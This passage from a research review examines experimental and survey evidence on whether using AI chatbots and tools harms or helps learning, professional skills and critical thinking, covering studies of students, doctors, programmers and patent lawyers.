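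### Lost practice or lost patience

The simplest explanation for the losses is that people who copied answers missed out on practice. In the fraction experiments, the control group worked through eleven or twelve problems by hand and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three final problems repeated one they had already done. Someone who had typed "answer?" to the AI had also seen that problem, but may never have tried to solve it.

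If this explanation is right, the AI group's ability to do fractions stayed about the same while the control group improved with practice. Researchers could test this by adding a third group that spends ten minutes on something unrelated. If the AI group did as well as the third group, it had only missed the practice. None of these studies included such a group, so they are evidence that AI users learned less, but not that they lost a skill they already had.

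Liu and colleagues focus more on motivation. They suggest that when a chatbot finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect problems to be solved that quickly, and working by hand starts to feel like more effort than it used to. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, and so give up sooner. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure what people expected or how hard the work felt.

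The skipped problems are the best evidence for this view. In all three experiments, extra skipping by the AI group accounts for about half of the gap in correct answers, and wrong answers account for the rest. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, unrelated to ability, because wrong guesses were not penalized. But people also skip problems they don't know how to do, and someone who has missed ten minutes of practice will know how to do fewer of them.

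The reading experiment fits the motivation account better. Five questions are unlikely to make an adult much better at reading, so the AI group can't have missed much reading practice. But they may have missed practice with the format, since the final questions were very similar to the earlier ones.

In Barcaui's study, people with ChatGPT spent less time studying, which suggests another way AI help could have lowered later performance. They may have finished the assignment sooner and gone on to something else, without becoming any less patient.

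### Whether taking the tool away caused the drop

A common objection is that the experiments measured a brief disruption rather than a failure to learn, because people do badly for a few minutes whenever they lose a tool they have just got used to. *Skinner's AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, describes Liu and colleagues' participants as going through a "conditioning-and-withdrawal cycle". The control group had also already spent ten minutes doing fractions by hand, while the AI group had to switch from asking questions to calculating.

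Experiment 1 is open to this objection, because only the AI group lost anything. In experiments 2 and 3, Liu and colleagues also gave the control group a sidebar, containing either worked solutions they had already seen or general reading tips, and removed it before the final problems. The instructions had also told the AI group at the start that ChatGPT wouldn't be available for some problems, although nothing warned them just before it was removed. So the gap can't be due merely to a panel disappearing from the screen. But losing a tool that supplies answers is much more of a shock than losing some tips, and these experiments can't rule out that this difference affected the results.

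The Turkish study provides better evidence because GPT Tutor students also lost their tool just before the exam. GPT Tutor had raised practice scores far more than GPT Base had, so its users had more help to lose. If losing help were enough to lower scores, they should have scored below the control group on the exam, but they didn't. Control students also had to put away their books and notes.

GPT Tutor students may have been doing more of the work themselves, which would have made the exam less of a change for them. A later test could settle this, because any disruption from losing the tool should be over by the next day. Barcaui still found a gap after 45 days, but his study has too many other problems to settle the matter by itself. Removing the tool may have exaggerated the losses in the short experiments, but it probably doesn't explain all of them.

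Another objection is that the stakes were low. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same amount and told them that their pay didn't depend on correct answers. This applied to both groups, so it can't create a difference between them by itself, but it could enlarge one. A participant who has put little effort into eleven problems may see no reason to start working for the last three, though she would if a grade depended on them.

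In the Turkish study, the exam did count toward a grade, and the GPT Base students still did worse, so scores can drop even when the result matters to students. The evidence that AI makes people give up more easily comes only from experiments in which giving up had no penalty, so that effect may depend on low stakes.

### From one session to years of use

Liu and colleagues worry that small effects could add up over months and years until they are hard to reverse. They acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether this happens. They tested people right after taking the AI away, so they don't know whether the drop would have lasted until the next day.

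Researchers also can't calculate the long-term effect by multiplying the loss from one session. Losing 0.2 SD in one session doesn't imply losing 2 SD in ten. The losses might build on one another in a subject like math, where a student who never masters fractions will have trouble with algebra. They might also fade if students catch up while revising for exams, or if they stop copying answers after a bad mark.

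The Turkish study offers a little evidence on whether students' habits improve with experience. In the first session, 67 percent of students' opening messages to GPT Base either pasted in the question or asked for the answer. By the fourth session the figure was 62 percent, so a term of graded exams had barely changed how they used the chatbot. But these sessions covered only 15 percent of the term's math, and students learned the rest in their usual lessons. The results could be quite different if students did most of their practice with a chatbot for a year.

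## Experiments in which AI access raised learning

In several other randomized experiments, people who had used AI did as well as or better than the control group on a later unaided test. One of these experiments used an ordinary chatbot, much like the one that lowered exam scores in Turkey.

### A timed assignment with ordinary ChatGPT

In the two-room experiment described earlier, Contractor and Reyes tested 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective college in Vermont, in spring 2025. Each student got one of three topics that most of them knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. They had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone received an introductory text and could search the web. Students in the AI rooms could also use any chatbot, and had a ChatGPT account open on their screens. Then everyone answered five multiple-choice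 questions without help.

About a week later, all but six of the students came back for a longer test and another essay on the same topic, again without AI. Nobody had told them to expect this.

| | Control group | Effect of AI access | Effect in SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test right after studying | 56.3% correct | +7.2 points | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | +3.9 points | 0.21 |
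| First essay (AI group could use AI) | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 | 0.34 |
| Unaided essay a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 | 0.24 |

These are the effects of having access to AI, and about 30 percent of the students in the AI rooms didn't use it. Among those who did, the estimated gains on the two tests were 0.41 and 0.30 SD.

The result of the first test should be adjusted downward for cheating. About 11 percent of the AI group later admitted using unauthorized help during the test, compared with 1 percent of the control group. Leaving those students out cuts the effect from 0.28 SD to 0.15. Neither students nor supervisors reported any cheating on the second test, so its estimate is less likely to be distorted by cheating, but it is imprecise, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.44 SD.

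The result for the unaided essay is in the same direction and similarly uncertain. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that essay quality changed little while students had AI, but in the October version they reported a clear improvement.

Students with AI didn't study for longer, but they spent a smaller share of their time writing (by about 5 percentage points) and a larger share reading and searching (by about 4 points). They also seem to have enjoyed the task more.

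### How the same tool can raise or lower learning

Contractor and Reyes explain these results with a mathematical model of a student doing an assignment. She divides her effort between research (reading and searching), r, and writing, w. Both add to her knowledge, K. The quality of her essay, Q, depends on how much effort she puts into writing it and on what she knows. With every constant in the model set to 1, this gives:

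K = r + w

Q = w + K

She wants knowledge and she wants a good essay, but effort is unpleasant, and each extra bit costs her more than the last. So she chooses r and w to make the following as large as possible:

K + Q − (r² + w²) / 2

Her best choice is r = 2 and w = 3, which gives her 5 units of knowledge. Much of her motivation comes from the essay. If she cared only about knowledge, she would choose r = 1 and w = 1 and learn 2 units.

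As a tutor, AI makes her research more productive, because she can ask about whatever she doesn't understand. Suppose each unit of research now gives her 1.5 units of knowledge. Research is now more worthwhile, so she also does more of it.

When AI writes a student's essay, neither her writing nor her knowledge can improve what she hands in. She loses one of her two reasons to work, but she still makes some effort because she values knowledge for its own sake.

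| | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI as tutor | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| AI as tutor and writer | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a student who delegates work to AI can end up knowing less than she would have without it, even with a good tutor available. In this example, AI would have to double the productivity of her research for her to know as much as she would have without it.

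She will also delegate before AI can write as well as she can. Her own essay, written with the tutor's help, would have a quality of 10.5, but delegating saves her so much effort that she is better off doing it once AI's essay reaches about 7.4. The more she values knowledge, the better AI's essay has to be before she delegates. Delegation will therefore tend to select students who would have worked less anyway.

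On this account, access raised scores at Middlebury because students gained more from tutoring than they lost from delegation. The model also implies that students who have AI write for them should lose their advantage when they work alone. The chat logs fit that prediction, but the evidence is limited. Students who only delegated produced first essays 1.5 SD better than the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were slightly worse than the control group's. Students who used ChatGPT only for things like explanations and feedback still scored 0.24 SD above the control group on the second test.

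However, a research assistant who read the logs classified only seven students as delegating, while a language model classified 18 that way from the same logs. The students also chose how to use the tool, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Contractor and Reyes built the model to explain their results, so its fit with the main findings isn't independent evidence for it. They also assume that AI makes research more productive. A chatbot that explained things wrongly, as GPT-4 often did with the Turkish math problems, could make it less productive.

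### Learning per hour and hours spent

AI can change both how much students learn per hour and how many hours they work. Contractor and Reyes distinguish these two effects and designed their experiment to measure only the first. Students had 35 minutes for the task and could stop early, but they couldn't leave until at least 50 minutes into the session. Unlike students writing an essay at home, they therefore had little to gain by rushing. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task.

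Control students got 31 percent of the questions right before studying and 56 percent right afterward, a gain of about 26 points. Students with AI gained about 33 points. By a rough calculation that assumes learning rises in proportion to time, a student with AI would need at least 27 of the 35 minutes to learn as much as a student who worked the full time without it. Based on the test a week later, she would need at least 29 minutes.

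In Barcaui's experiment, where students chose how long to study, those with ChatGPT reported spending 45 percent less time than the control group. A cut that large would turn the Middlebury gain into a substantial loss. This calculation probably overstates how much students lose by stopping early, since the last few minutes of study tend to teach less than the first. Still, Contractor and Reyes say that their findings don't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

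### Other tasks and other tools

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, let people work at their own pace and still found no loss. They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, and gave each an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. Participants had to study a short report, work out what was wrong and reply with a proposed solution. Half had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and people in both groups could earn up to about $18 for good answers.

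AI improved the replies by 1.24 SD for people with less education and 0.83 SD for people with more. Everyone then worked without AI to answer three questions about the case. Among less-educated people, those who had used AI scored 0.17 SD higher than the control group. Among more-educated people, the difference was 0.07 SD, which could easily be due to chance.

Cruces and colleagues describe this gain as "carry over" rather than learning. The questions came immediately after the task and concerned the same case, and the whole gain came from the question about the cause of the problem. Someone whom the assistant had told the cause could repeat it, while someone in the control group might never have found it. A new case would have been a better test of whether people had improved at solving business problems.

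Even remembering the answer seems to have taken some effort. Among people who asked the assistant for help with most of the task, those who spent longer than average wrote no better replies than those who spent less, but scored about 0.67 SD higher on the questions afterward. People chose their own pace, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who chose to take longer.

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also found that students produced better work with AI, but it found no detectable gain in knowledge. In the experiment, 117 university students spent two hours reading about education and writing an essay in English, their second language, and then had an hour to revise it. One group had no extra help, one had ChatGPT, one could chat with an expert in academic writing, and one had software that checked their writing. The researchers set ChatGPT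 to give advice rather than write the essay, but some students got around this by copying its example sentences.

Essays in the ChatGPT group improved by about two points more than in each of the other groups, including the one with the human expert. But the four groups did about equally well on a test of the material and on a test of applying it to health care.

This result is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT affects learning. Each group had only 25 to 35 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one at Middlebury. The students had also done most of their reading before ChatGPT became available.

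The "metacognitive laziness" in the title means leaving the planning and checking of one's work to AI. The evidence is computer records showing that ChatGPT users went back and forth between the chatbot and their essay, while students with the human expert returned more often to the reading. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness.

The physicist Gregory Kestin and his colleagues at Harvard tested an AI tutor they had built for their own course. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports on 194 students who studied surface tension and fluid flow in consecutive weeks. Each student learned one topic from the tutor and the other in class. They learned more from the tutor, and in less time.

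The class was a demanding comparison because, according to the broadcaster KQED, Kestin's students normally work on problems together before he explains anything. The tutor used the same activities and the feedback notes he had prepared for class, and it was instructed to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer. Its success is evidence for a carefully prepared lesson delivered by a chatbot, and students might not do as well with an ordinary chatbot and no lesson plan. Students using the tutor can also work at their own speed, which might account for some of the gain.

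### Why the results conflict

Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 14 other randomized experiments in which students used AI while learning and later took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (margin of error 0.08 to 0.29).

That average may be somewhat too high. The comparison covers only students, so it leaves out the experiments by Liu and colleagues. It also omits Barcaui's study, which seems to meet the criteria and would probably lower the average by a few hundredths of an SD. Some of the largest gains come from small studies of medical and dental students, and small studies with disappointing results are less likely to get published.

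One of the 14 experiments closely resembles the one at Middlebury but found almost no effect. Franco and colleagues had 572 students at the University of Nottingham study Esperanto in a supervised lab, with a 15-minute lesson followed by about 20 minutes of practice questions. The students had a financial incentive to do well on the exam. Those who could use ordinary ChatGPT as they liked scored only 0.04 SD higher than the control group, and they attempted fewer practice questions.

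Middlebury students with AI wrote less and read more. The test covered facts and concepts that they could learn by reading. Fischer and colleagues found a similar gain, 0.34 SD, when students in Berlin studied economics texts with an AI tutor.

AI may therefore help when people need an explanation and hurt when they need practice. This would also fit the losses in math, where the control groups practiced the kind of problem on the test. None of these experiments tested the idea directly, and it has exceptions. Barcaui found a large loss on a test of facts and concepts, though his ChatGPT users had studied much less. In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM Team found a gain of 0.26 SD in math when teachers used an AI tutoring feature in half of their weekly lessons.

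The evidence on tool design is better, because researchers can assign different versions at random. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners toward using AI as a tutor, either by changing the tool or by giving instructions. In four, those learners scored between 0.13 and 0.78 SD higher on later tests than learners who used the same AI without steering. The largest difference comes from Hou and colleagues, who had 95 undergraduates review construction engineering. Compared with students who had only lecture slides, those with AI and a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 SD higher, and those with AI alone scored 0.09 SD higher.

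The evidence on prior knowledge is harder to interpret. Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) describes experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in which chatbots most harmed the programming students who knew least at the start. But the Middlebury students gained even though they were also new to their topics. They were generally strong students, which may have helped them ask good questions and notice bad answers.

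| What differed | Examples | How far it explains the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design of the tool | In Turkey, GPT Base lowered exam scores and GPT Tutor did not | A good deal, though ordinary ChatGPT helped at Middlebury |
| What the control group did | Solved problems in the math experiments; read and wrote at Middlebury | Probably a good deal, but no experiment tested it directly |
| Free or fixed time | Barcaui's ChatGPT users studied for much less time than his control group; both Middlebury groups spent 33 minutes | Part of Barcaui's loss, but not the loss in Turkey, where lessons had a fixed length |
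| Stakes | Grades in Turkey, prize money at Middlebury, no reward for correct answers in Liu and colleagues' experiments | Not much, since scores fell both with and without stakes |
| Prior knowledge | Beginners lost most in Lehmann and colleagues' experiments but gained at Middlebury | Unclear |
| Delay before the test | The Middlebury gain shrank from 7.2 to 3.9 points in a week; Barcaui found a loss after 45 days | Unclear, since the two experiments differed in many other ways |

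Whether students expect a test may matter, as well as the stakes. Students at Middlebury knew they would be tested as soon as they finished studying, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a prize draw, so they had a reason to learn the material as well as finish the essay. Barcaui's students faced a surprise test. In the earlier experiments on offloading, people who expected a memory test lost almost nothing by using a tool. But knowing about the exam didn't protect the GPT Base students in Turkey.

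### What the meta-analyses add

A good meta-analysis could help settle these disagreements, but the two prominent ones that Lawson and colleagues re-examined are unreliable. The retracted one, published by Wang and Fan in 2025, reported large gains from ChatGPT. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that six days later, Bartoš and colleagues published a reanalysis of the same data that found substantial publication bias, the tendency for favorable results to be published more often. It adds that the reanalysis got far less attention and that the journal took almost a year to act.

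The other prominent meta-analysis, by Deng and colleagues, found an average gain of about 0.7 SD. Besides the poorly matched groups and assisted final tests already mentioned, it relied on students' own reports to measure higher-order thinking, according to Microsoft's review. O'Neill audited 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education and found serious faults in every one, according to Strohmaier and colleagues.

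Strohmaier and colleagues update their meta-analysis on mathematics every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. It finds an average gain of 0.52 SD, with a margin of error from 0.32 to 0.72, and no evidence of publication bias. An earlier version, which Aysa Fan cites in her review of skill formation, put the gain at 0.42 SD and warned of substantial publication bias. The conclusion about bias reversed in less than a year and could change again.

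The 0.52 figure also averages over different uses of AI. The gains were larger when AI supplemented a teacher's instruction than when it replaced that instruction. They were also larger when students worked in groups, with a teacher or in tutoring sessions than when they worked alone. A school that just lets students use a chatbot for homework shouldn't expect the same result.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten programming studies and found an average gain of 0.14 SD. The margin of error runs from a loss of 0.18 SD to a gain of 0.47 SD, so the true average effect could be negative or positive. Some of the studies let students use AI during the test, so the result doesn't measure only unaided performance.

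## Skills at work: losing an old one and failing to gain a new one

At work, AI could make experts lose skills or keep trainees from gaining them. Researchers can test whether an experienced doctor has lost a skill by comparing her unaided work before and after a period of using AI. The same comparison is misleading for a trainee, who should be improving. If his unaided score is the same after a year with AI, he may have missed a year's progress, and researchers can only tell by comparing trainees who use AI with a similar group who train without it.

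The same person can be an expert at one task and a learner at another. Fan treats expertise as specific to the task, so a professional programmer counts as a learner when she starts using a library (a package of ready-made code) that is new to her.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of experts losing a skill comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

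Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI for detecting polyps. The AI, which was not a language model, marked possible polyps in the camera's picture while the doctor carried out the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the results for 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4 percent). This is a drop of six points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

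The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months. According to the review, changes in patients, the season or general trends could therefore also explain the result.

A change in patients may have contributed to the Polish drop, but it probably wasn't the whole cause. The drop remained after a statistical adjustment for other factors. In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found that the odds of finding a polyp rose by about 20 percent with every five years of a patient's age. At that rate, the Polish patients would have had to be about nine years younger in the second period for age alone to explain the drop. This estimate is rough because the Norwegian trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimeters rather than adenomas.

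Workload is harder to rule out. Doctors who fit more examinations into a day may hurry and miss polyps without having lost any skill. Adjusting for patients' characteristics wouldn't correct for this rushing. Researchers would need to know how long the doctors spent looking for polyps, and whether detection also fell at busy clinics that had no AI.

The Norwegian trial also tested for deskilling and found none. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found them in 31.9 percent before AI, 39.5 percent with it, and 36.3 percent after its removal. Adjusting for differences between patients eliminated almost all of the increase from 31.9 to 36.3 percent.

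Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors in the Polish study were still using AI in some examinations while doing others without it, whereas those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. Another study they cite found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI marks the polyps. A doctor who carries that habit into an unaided examination will miss more polyps, but she may recover once she has to search for herself every time.

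The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also doesn't show whether AI held back the less experienced doctors, because it had no group that trained without AI.

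*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison, and the doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two talented people could have produced the difference.

### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

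The clearest evidence on failing to gain a skill comes from a randomized experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Nearly all had at least four years' experience. The study was done at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot.

Each person had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. All of them had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding Trio's main concepts.

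The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the control group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group therefore scored about a quarter lower, a gap of 17 percentage points that Shen and Tamkin describe as "17%". Their paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The difference is 0.74 SD, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 because each group had 26 people.

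The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison probably understates how much the assistant helped, because four people in the control group reached the 35-minute limit before finishing the second program and would have needed longer. Everyone with AI finished both programs.

Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because it made more mistakes. The typical control participant ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some errors were specific to Trio, and fixing them meant understanding ideas that came up in the quiz. The gap in quiz scores was also widest on the questions about finding bugs. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

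The researchers also watched recordings of people's screens and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
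| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, close to the control group's 67 percent, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33 percent. This doesn't show that AI does no harm to people who use it well, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks only about concepts may be a better programmer to begin with, and someone who keeps asking for fixes may already be struggling. The comparison is also unfair because it sets the better half of the AI users against the whole control group, whose own better half must have averaged above 67 percent.

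The study's setup may have encouraged participants to delegate to the AI. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could, paid a flat $150, and gave them no reason to expect to use Trio again. A programmer who will depend on a library for the next year has more reason to understand it, although she may also have a deadline. Unlike the GPT Base students in Turkey, the AI users in this study reported learning less than the control group did, and some wrote afterward that they had been "lazy".

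### Workers who kept or gained skill

Two studies of people doing their own jobs found that some of them were better at unaided work after using AI.

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month randomized experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. The plan in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) was to give about two-thirds of them an AI drafting tool for their daily work and train them to use it. Experts scored test assignments without knowing which lawyers had AI. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that drafts written with AI were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90.

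After 90 days, all the lawyers also had to correct existing drafts without AI. A Korean summary of the experiment, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that senior lawyers who had been using AI scored 0.45 SD higher than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) showed no average gain, even though AI had improved their drafts more than the seniors'. Autor told Fortune that young professionals should beware of an "illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

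One possible reason is that working with the tool involves a lot of correcting drafts, the skill the unaided test measured. A senior lawyer who can see what is wrong with an AI draft gets useful practice, while a junior who can't may just approve it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that juniors with AI had both more high scores and more low scores than juniors without it, so some may have benefited.

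But the result for juniors is very uncertain. Only 24 of them did the unaided task, including seven in the control group. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 0.9 SD in either direction, so the tool could have helped juniors as much as it helped seniors, or done them serious harm. About a third of the 133 lawyers dropped out before the end. Google paid for the experiment, supplied the tool and employs six of the seven researchers.

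In the other study, the least skilled workers gained the most while they had AI. *Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gave them an AI assistant at different times, and compared agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies and was trained on the conversations of the company's best agents. Riva and colleagues report that it raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average and by 30 percent among the least skilled and least experienced. The most skilled agents got only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

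When the AI assistant went down, support agents kept part of their gains, which suggests that they had learned something from its replies. These outages are a useful test because the agents had been using AI for months and were doing their usual work. Support agents see similar problems every day, so they may be able to reuse a good reply, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers needed each piece of code only once.

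Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that law students in a University of Minnesota experiment who used AI early in a project also still benefited in later stages, when they no longer had it. They were continuing the same project, so they may have carried over good material rather than become better at legal reasoning. The Argentine adults may similarly have remembered the cause of their imaginary business's problem.

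*Generative AI at work* and the patent experiment are evidence that professionals don't inevitably get worse at their jobs when they use AI, but neither settles whether beginners learn a profession properly with it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is a much larger study, though it didn't assign anyone to use AI. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among qualifiers for two elite contests, the ICPC and IOI. But a contest that admits only skilled people will tend to leave out anyone who used AI instead of practicing, so the exception doesn't show that elite programmers can safely delegate work to AI.

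### Does a lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

Losing a skill does little harm if a tool reliably does the task and nobody needs the skill for anything else. Shen and Tamkin, for example, left code writing out of their quiz partly because a programmer who forgets the exact wording of a command can look it up in seconds.

The skill of checking the tool's work is harder to give up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system marks 90 of every 100 polyps and a doctor working alone would find 70. If the two miss polyps independently, the doctor finds seven of the 10 that the AI leaves unmarked, so together they miss three. If her own skill falls to 50 in 100, they miss five, which is two-thirds more, even though the tool works as well as before. With a system that marks 99 of every 100, the same loss of skill would raise the number missed from 0.3 to 0.5. The skill to check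 therefore matters less as tools improve, provided that the tool is that good at the specific task.

People don't always use the skills they have. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts, directed the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often pasted its output and checked it superficially. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding also tended to get less of the task done, so an employer who rewards only output may discourage the checking that good output depends on.

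Rare failures matter most when someone has to take over at once. A programmer whose assistant goes offline can usually wait an hour, but a pilot whose automatic controls fail must immediately fly by hand, a skill that depends heavily on recent practice. A very reliable system makes taking over harder because it gives people fewer occasions to practice.

Even if today's experts keep their skills, they will eventually retire and need replacing. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how lawyers usually learn the job. A junior drafts a memo, a senior marks it up, and the junior revises it. If AI writes the draft, the firm still gets its memo, but the junior misses the part of the work that teaches her to construct an argument. The firm may not notice for years, and by then she may have left.

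AI may also keep some junior workers from being hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment fell by 16 percent in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces work rather than assisting with it. Payroll records can't prove that AI was the cause, but fewer entry-level jobs would mean fewer people learning on the job, even if AI doesn't impair the learning of those who are hired.

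AI could also speed up training, as it seems to have done for new customer-support agents. But similar problems recur constantly in that job, and the agents could benefit within months. Autor and colleagues counted patent lawyers as junior for their first seven years, and their experiment lasted three months.

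## Critical thinking and judging one's own understanding

A doctor who looks for polyps that an AI system has missed is thinking critically, and so is a lawyer who finds the faults in an AI's draft. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) defines critical thinking as the ability to analyze, combine and evaluate information to reach a reasoned decision. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a combination of openness to other views, which keeps people from being rigid, and skepticism about evidence, which keeps them from being gullible.

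Critical thinking depends on knowing something about the subject. The student writing about carbon capture may know to question a chatbot's figures, but she can't tell which ones look wrong unless she has some idea of how much carbon dioxide a plant can capture. So if AI causes people to learn less about a subject, it will probably also make them worse at judging claims about it, even if they remain just as skeptical.

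People also have to decide to use the ability they have. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked office workers and other professionals why they didn't think critically when using AI. Some lacked the ability because they didn't know the subject well enough to improve the AI's answer. Some hadn't realized there was a need, lacked the time or didn't see it as part of their job, and these reasons could stop even people who have the ability from using it.

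### What the surveys measured

Three surveys have strongly influenced the debate about AI and critical thinking. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. The workers said they had thought critically in 59 percent of these examples. They were less likely to say so when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they were more confident in their own. Overall, they felt that critical thinking took less effort with AI than without it.

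All of this is self-reported. Nobody graded the workers' thinking or checked whether the AI's answers were right. Less effort could mean that people thought carelessly, or that the AI had done part of the job well. Many workers did describe checking the AI's output. Of the 319, 125 said they tested it against clear criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 said they compared it with outside sources.

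News coverage went further than the survey did. The headline of Berger's (2025) Fortune report on the survey, *AI might already be warping our brains*, included the warning that AI could leave people's judgment "atrophied and unprepared". Those words come from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarize Lisanne Bainbridge's older argument about automation in general, not from the survey's findings.

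*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited partly through social media. People who used AI tools more tended to have lower critical thinking scores. The questionnaire drew partly on an established test of critical thinking, but most of the answers were ratings on a six-point scale, so the scores are largely self-reported. The survey also counted virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as AI tools, so the result isn't specifically about chatbots.

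The article gives two different correlations between AI use and critical thinking, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. AI use would account for about a quarter of the differences between people's critical thinking scores if the first figure is right, and nearly half if the second is. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another one and states that the conclusions are unaffected, but it doesn't explain why the two correlations differ. The corrected article still prints the same figures for education and gender in two tables that are supposed to describe different outcomes.

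Even if the numbers were right, they could have several explanations. The youngest people in Gerlich's survey used AI the most and had the lowest scores, and people with more education had higher scores. Nearly half of his sample had a doctorate, so it isn't much like the general population.

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities in spring 2025 about how much they trusted and used AI in their courses and how they usually approached their work. Students whose AI use was one standard deviation (SD) higher tended to report critical thinking about 0.41 SD lower and reflection, meaning how much they monitor and question their own understanding, 0.66 SD lower. This was also true of students who had used AI for longer.

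These answers are all self-reported and describe habits rather than ability. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, but also suggest that routine AI use weakens students' intellectual habits.

The three surveys can't show a decline because each questioned people only once. People who already disliked effortful thinking may simply have been more eager to use chatbots.

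### When people get the chatbot, and how long they have

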